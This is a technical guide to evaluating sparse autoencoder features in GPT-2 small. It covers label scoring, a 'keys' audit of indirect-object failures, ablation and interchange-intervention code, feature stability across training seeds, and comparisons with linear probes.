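| Studying how the dictionary is organised | features with too few activations to judge, such as fewer than 20 |

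Published minimum firing rates for features range from one token in a million (Ge et al.) to one in 1,000 (Fernandez-Boullon et al.). One in 1,000 is the upper edge of the main cluster of firing rates in Bloom's dictionary, so the stricter minimum probably excludes most of that dictionary. It may suit a study of common features, but its results don't apply to rarer ones.

Masking features is safer than deleting their rows from the weight matrices, because deletion renumbers every later feature and links to Neuronpedia then lead to the wrong pages.

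## Checking what a feature responds to and whether it matters

Even when an SAE reconstructs well and a feature fires at a reasonable rate, the feature can have the wrong label or no effect on GPT-2's predictions. Examples and test prompts can show what the feature responds to, but testing whether later blocks use it requires an intervention on the model.

### What a dashboard shows

A feature's dashboard on Neuronpedia starts with the passages where the feature activated most strongly, followed by a histogram of its activation strengths. Most activations are usually weak, so the top passages are a small and unusual sample. For example, feature 158 at block 8 has a density of 0.473%, or about 14,900 activations in the dashboard's text. Twenty top examples would cover roughly one in 740 of them.

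The dashboard also lists the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. These come from the weights, not from any text. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by GPT-2's output matrix gives one score for each token in the vocabulary:

```python
i = 158
scores = sae.W_dec[i] @ model.W_U
print([model.tokenizer.decode([t]) for t in scores.topk(10).indices.tolist()])
```

The scores describe only the direct path from the feature to the output. They leave out how blocks 8 to 11 use the feature, so the list may be meaningless for a feature that mainly affects a later attention head.

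### How automatic labels are written and scored

Most labels for Bloom's features come from a method that Neuronpedia lists as `oai_token-act-pair`. A language model reads passages in which each token is paired with the feature's activation on that token, then writes a short description of the feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one set of labels, and GPT-4o mini wrote a second label for some features.

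Detection is a common way to score a feature's label. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a detection pipeline from SAEBench. A labelling model writes the label from the ten passages with the highest activations and five others sampled by importance. An evaluating model then uses the label to predict whether the feature fires anywhere in each of 14 new passages. The score is the share of correct predictions.

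They describe 12 of the 14 passages as coming from the feature's own activations. An evaluator that always answered "yes" would therefore score at least 86%, and a detection score should be reported alongside this baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used 100 passages with the feature and 100 without, so a constant answer scores 50% and the paper's average of 0.72 is easier to interpret.

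Even fair scoring tests a label only on the kind of text that produced it. The "cryptographic keys" label of feature 17,491 scored 96 out of 100. If most of the web text passages that strongly activate the feature are about encryption, the label will score well, and the test may not include any passages about house keys.

High detection scores don't show that the model has learned anything, either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the labels for the resulting features could still score highly.

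### Labels that disagree

Neuronpedia gives two labels to each of these features at block 8:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 Turbo's label | GPT-4o mini's label | Most promoted tokens | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | national flags or slogans | the word "the"; notable quantities | "same", "slightest", "usual", "utmost" | 0.473% |
| 2025 | creative work or processes | companionship and relationships | "StreamerBot", "RandomRedditor", stray characters | 0.615% |
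| 18,262 | technology and programming | verbs and proper nouns indicating existence or identity | "b", "B", "Bs", "bs" | 0.332% |

The tokens that feature 158 promotes support the label "the", since "same", "slightest" and "utmost" usually follow that word. But "the" makes up around one in twenty words of English, and the feature fires on only one token in 211, so it must respond to a small subset of cases, which neither label identifies.

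The promoted tokens don't show whether feature 2025's label is correct. The top ten on Neuronpedia's list are junk tokens with nearly equal scores, from 0.62 to 0.64. "Friend", "friends" and "dear" are among the most suppressed tokens. They have some connection to companionship, but not enough to confirm the label.

Feature 18,262 promotes tokens that begin with "b", but neither of its labels mentions a letter. The second label has an average score of 49 on Neuronpedia, which suggests that it may be unreliable.

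The same check would have raised doubts about feature 17,491. Its promoted tokens include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding", which Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate with cryptography. These tokens also complete "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding", so a feature for the word "key" in any sense would explain them better.

### A test routine

A better label starts with examples from the whole range of activations. This code divides the range into five equal bands and prints up to five random passages from each:

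```python
import random

i, hits = 17491, []

with torch.no_grad():
    for batch in ref_batches:
        _, cache = model.run_with_cache(batch, names_filter=hook_name)
        a = sae.encode(cache[hook_name])[..., i]
        for row, pos in (a > 0).nonzero().tolist():
            if pos > 0:
                context = batch[row, max(1, pos - 15):pos + 1]
                hits.append((a[row, pos].item(), context))

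top = max(h[0] for h in hits)
for band in range(5):
    group = [h for h in hits if min(int(5 * h[0] / top), 4) == band]
    print("band", band + 1, "of 5:", len(group), "activations")
    for act, context in random.sample(group, min(5, len(group))):
        print(f"{act:7.2f}  {model.tokenizer.decode(context)!r}")
```

Each passage ends at the token where the feature fires, because later text can't have influenced the activation. If the passages in the top activation band are all about encryption but those in the middle bands mention pianos and car doors, an encryption label describes only the top band. It helps to have someone judge the passages without seeing the activations, because knowing that an activation is high makes almost any passage seem to fit the label.

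These examples all start from an activation, so they can't reveal cases where the concept is present and the feature stays silent. That takes prompts written for the purpose, including near misses that share the topic or the word but not both. For feature 17,491, a first set could be:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| She encrypted the file and sent him the keys | the sense in the label |
| She locked the car and gave him the keys | the same word for an object |
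| The pianist rested her hands on the keys | another sense of the word |
| She encrypted the file and sent him the password | the labelled topic without the word |
| She locked the car and gave him the remote | the everyday topic without the word |
| The key to a good soup is patience | the singular, used figuratively |

It is best to write down the expected result for each prompt before running the model. If the feature fires on the first three prompts and not on the fourth or fifth, it responds to the word. If it fires on the first and fourth only, the label is right. A real test needs ten or twenty prompts of each kind, because two sentences can differ in many unintended ways.

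Precision and recall summarise the results. Precision is the share of activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of fitting cases in which the feature fires. A dashboard gives some idea of precision at high activations, but no idea of recall.

### An audit of GPT-2 small's failures

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit of indirect object identification, from May 2026, shows how far a convincing label and a huge effect size can mislead.

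A program generated the 300 prompts from four sentence templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects. GPT-2 continued each prompt by three tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. A trial counted as a success if the first word-like token was the recipient's name. The model succeeded on 239 of the 300 prompts (79.7%).

Each of the 24,576 features at block 8 was tested for a difference in mean activation between failed and successful prompts, using Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. The Holm correction then limited false positives across these tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 24,576, the next with 0.05 / 24,575, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. After correction, 146 features differed significantly between the groups. Feature 17,491 had the largest effect, with a Cohen's *d* of 2.93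 (0.8 is considered large).

The phrase "the keys" was as closely associated with failure as the cryptography feature was. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255, and the feature fired on 42 failures and 3 successes. These counts therefore don't show whether the phrase causes failures by activating the feature, which would then interfere with the search for the recipient.

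The feature's predictive power can be compared with that of a simple text search. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, where guessing gives 0.5. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" has an AUC of

$$\frac{1 + 42/61 - 3/239}{2} = 0.838$$

The feature's AUC was 0.839. So its activation said almost nothing about failure beyond whether the word was there.

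Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the feature on the 45 "keys" prompts | accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4% |
| Predict failure from the raw 768 numbers instead of features | AUC of 0.929, against 0.927 for the 100 strongest features |
| Repeat the audit on five sets of prompts with different random seeds | "keys" failed 75% to 93% of the time; feature 17,491 came first once |

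The effect of the word is real, since it appeared with every seed tested. The evidence for singling out feature 17,491 is much weaker. Using the top five or top ten features gave AUCs of 0.838 and 0.837, no better than using one alone, so the leading features probably carry the same information about the word. Which one ranks first then depends on small differences between sets of prompts.

Without the "keys" prompts, only 5 features passed the Holm correction, and the largest effect fell to about 1.40. Most of the 146 significant features therefore depended on that one word.

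The paper doesn't report what GPT-2 predicted instead of the name, so some failures may be reasonable continuations. "John gave the keys to" can continue with "the car" or "the house", and the scoring rule counts that as a failure even if the model can identify the recipient. One result that fits this explanation is that feature 10,036, labelled as being about granting or offering something to others, was weaker on the failed prompts, with an average of 1.19 against 2.75. If GPT-2 treats "to" as part of a phrase like "the keys to the car", a feature for giving should be weaker there. The model's predictions are available, so anyone can check this.

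The audit has other limits. It covers only one task, one layer and one SAE. One person interpreted the labels, and the activations are averages over the last three tokens.

### Removing a single feature

The first control is an ablation. It subtracts what the feature contributes to the reconstruction and leaves the rest of the residual stream vector alone:

$$x' = x - f_i d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. This gives the same vector as setting the feature to zero while keeping the error term.

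```python
prompt = "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the keys to"
i = 17491

def remove_feature(act, hook):
    strength = sae.encode(act)[..., i]
    strength[:, 0] = 0                        # leave the first position alone
    return act - strength.unsqueeze(-1) * sae.W_dec[i]

def show(logits):
    p = logits[0, -1].softmax(dim=-1)
    for word in [" Mary", " John", " the"]:
        print(word, round(p[model.to_single_token(word)].item(), 4))

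with torch.no_grad():
    show(model(prompt))
    show(model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[(hook_name, remove_feature)]))
```

Printing the probabilities gives more information than checking whether the answer is correct. An ablation could double the probability of "Mary" and still leave "the" as the top prediction, so accuracy would not change. The probability of "the" also tests the explanation about "the keys to the car".

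In the audit, accuracy fell from three correct answers out of 45 (6.7%) to two (4.4%) after ablation, a difference too small to be evidence that the feature helps. But the result does rule out a large recovery. With two of 45 correct, the true accuracy after ablation is unlikely to be above about 15%, while GPT-2 got 92.5% of the other prompts right. Accuracy on those other prompts didn't change, which was almost guaranteed because the feature was almost inactive on them and the ablation subtracted very little.

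Removing this feature at this layer is not enough to repair the failures, but "keys" could still cause them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the damage may happen before block 8, or that several features share the effect. The top ten features have similar scores, which makes the second explanation plausible, and subtracting all ten together would test it. The ablation may also be incomplete, because L1 shrinkage leaves part of a feature's contribution in the reconstruction error.

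To narrow this down with a broader test, one can run the same prompt with "the book" instead of "the keys", take the entire vector at "book" at the input to block 8, and use it to replace the vector at "keys" in the original run. If GPT-2 still fails, the relevant information has already moved to later tokens, and no edit of features at "keys" alone could have worked at this layer. If it recovers, the vector contains the cause, and one can look for the features responsible.

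A positive result also needs a control, because any large enough change to the residual stream can alter a prediction. A useful control is to remove another feature with a similar activation at the same token and compare the effects.

### The 2024 test on cities, countries and continents

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) uses interchange interventions, which copy values from one run into another, to test whether SAEs separate a city's country from its continent. If some features encode only the country, copying their values from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should change the country to Japan but leave the continent as Europe.

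They used 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent GPT-2 small knew, and put five solved examples before each question. For each SAE, they trained a mask that selected which features to copy at the city's token. The score was the average of two accuracies, one for changing the targeted fact and one for preserving the other. Changing nothing would score around 50, since the preserved fact would always be right and the targeted one nearly always wrong.

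The lower benchmark applied the same mask to the 768 raw coordinates of the residual stream, which the paper calls neurons. The upper one was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training examples of the task to learn the directions that separate the two facts. These are the scores for changing the country while preserving the continent:

| Method | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Answers still correct after reconstruction alone, layers 1 and 5 |
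|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 100%, 100% |
| Raw coordinates | 71 | 73 | 100%, 100% |
| OpenAI's SAE | 73 | 70 | 95%, 88% |
| Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 | 56%, 77% |
| Apollo Research's two SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 | 67% and 1%, 83% to 84% |

DAS shows that directions for the two facts, country and continent, exist. OpenAI's SAE was about as good as the raw coordinates at finding them, and the other SAEs were worse. On the raw coordinates at layer 1, the intervention changed the country correctly 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time, so the difficulty was separating the two facts.

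The low scores for Bloom's SAEs are hard to interpret. The paper doesn't mention adding the reconstruction error back, so the scores may reflect poor reconstruction as much as poor separation. In the appendix, the squared error of Bloom's SAEs also rises without explanation from 1,178 at layer 6 to 19,557 at layer 8 and 532,813 at layer 10, while OpenAI's rises only from 840 to 3,297. Bloom's own figures show at least 91% of variance explained at every layer, so the jump looks more like a mismatch between the SAE and its input than a property of the SAE. The result for OpenAI's SAE is more reliable evidence that sparse features weren't better than raw coordinates on this task.

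Later work has made this less surprising. SAEs trained with different random seeds learn only some of the same features, and in comparisons on larger models, methods trained for the task also do better than SAEs.

### Do other training runs find the same features?

If a feature is a natural unit of the model's computation, an SAE trained from a different random initialisation should find it too. Paulo and Belrose tested this by pairing the features of two SAEs to maximise their total similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 30% of features were shared in a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in an SAE with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160m. Some unshared features still had accurate labels, so a single run misses features that people could interpret.

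Those were TopK SAEs trained on MLP outputs. For GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which ReLU SAEs shared over 90% of their features, and they also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK in their own tests.

Gerasimov and colleagues have since studied the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7 in detail, with 96 seeds in the main experiment. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a feature with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% do. All these SAEs have 16,384 features:

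| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

This suggests that the features in Bloom's set are stable too, since it uses ReLU and an L1 penalty and has a similar L0 at block 8. The exact percentages may differ because his SAEs are wider and he trained them on different text. The drawback is that the ReLU SAE reconstructs worse than the TopK SAE at about the same L0.

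Unstable features in the TopK SAEs fired less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%. Their labels more often described spelling, with 38.9% containing the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features. Removing random groups of unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's loss much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed.

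That seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important TopK features usually had no counterpart in another run. Both results can be true, because a few exceptional features, such as those for the huge vector at the first position, would barely affect the results for random groups.

Unstable features together span much the same space in each training run, although their individual directions differ, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, and each run learns a different set.

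For block 8, a user can look for a feature in Bloom's second SAE of the same width:

```python
other = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gpt2-small-res-jb-feature-splitting",
    sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre_24576", device=device
)
sim = torch.cosine_similarity(sae.W_dec[i].unsqueeze(0), other.W_dec, dim=-1)
print(sim.max().item(), sim.argmax().item())
```

A similarity above 0.7 means the feature doesn't depend on the details of one run. This is weaker evidence than a match between SAEs trained with different seeds, because the logs list the same seed for both SAEs. A low similarity is a reason to describe the finding in terms of a group of features, or to check it with a method that doesn't use the SAE.

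### Comparison with linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on activation vectors with known labels. The audit's control was a probe on the raw activations, and it predicted failure as well as the SAE features did.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale, using Gemma 2 9B and 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

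They tested whether having SAE probes available would help someone who picks the best method for each task using validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered average performance on new data. SAE probes also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test data differed from the training data, for example in another language.

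This is strong evidence against using current SAEs to detect a property for which labelled examples exist, but weaker evidence against using them to find a property nobody has thought of. Training a probe requires someone to choose the question and label the data first, while an SAE offers thousands of candidates without either step, each with examples a person can read. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't discount other uses, and cite a few successes, including removing bias from a classifier. Researchers also used SAEs on GPT-2 small's attention layers to find that, in indirect object identification, the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and", which earlier studies of the task had missed.

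The audit is a small example of the same advantage. The probe on raw activations could predict failure, but its 768 weights don't identify a word. Feature 17,491 led to "keys" even though its label was wrong. A table of failures by object would have led there faster, but only for someone who already suspected the object. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to detect faulty datasets and misleading patterns in them, then found that simpler methods also worked.

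The candidate features a search finds can also depend on the dataset. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. On the dataset used for the search, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. Both were erratic on other datasets. The same SAE contained better features for some of those datasets, but the search on the first dataset had not selected them. A search for candidates should therefore use more than one dataset, with another kept for the final test.
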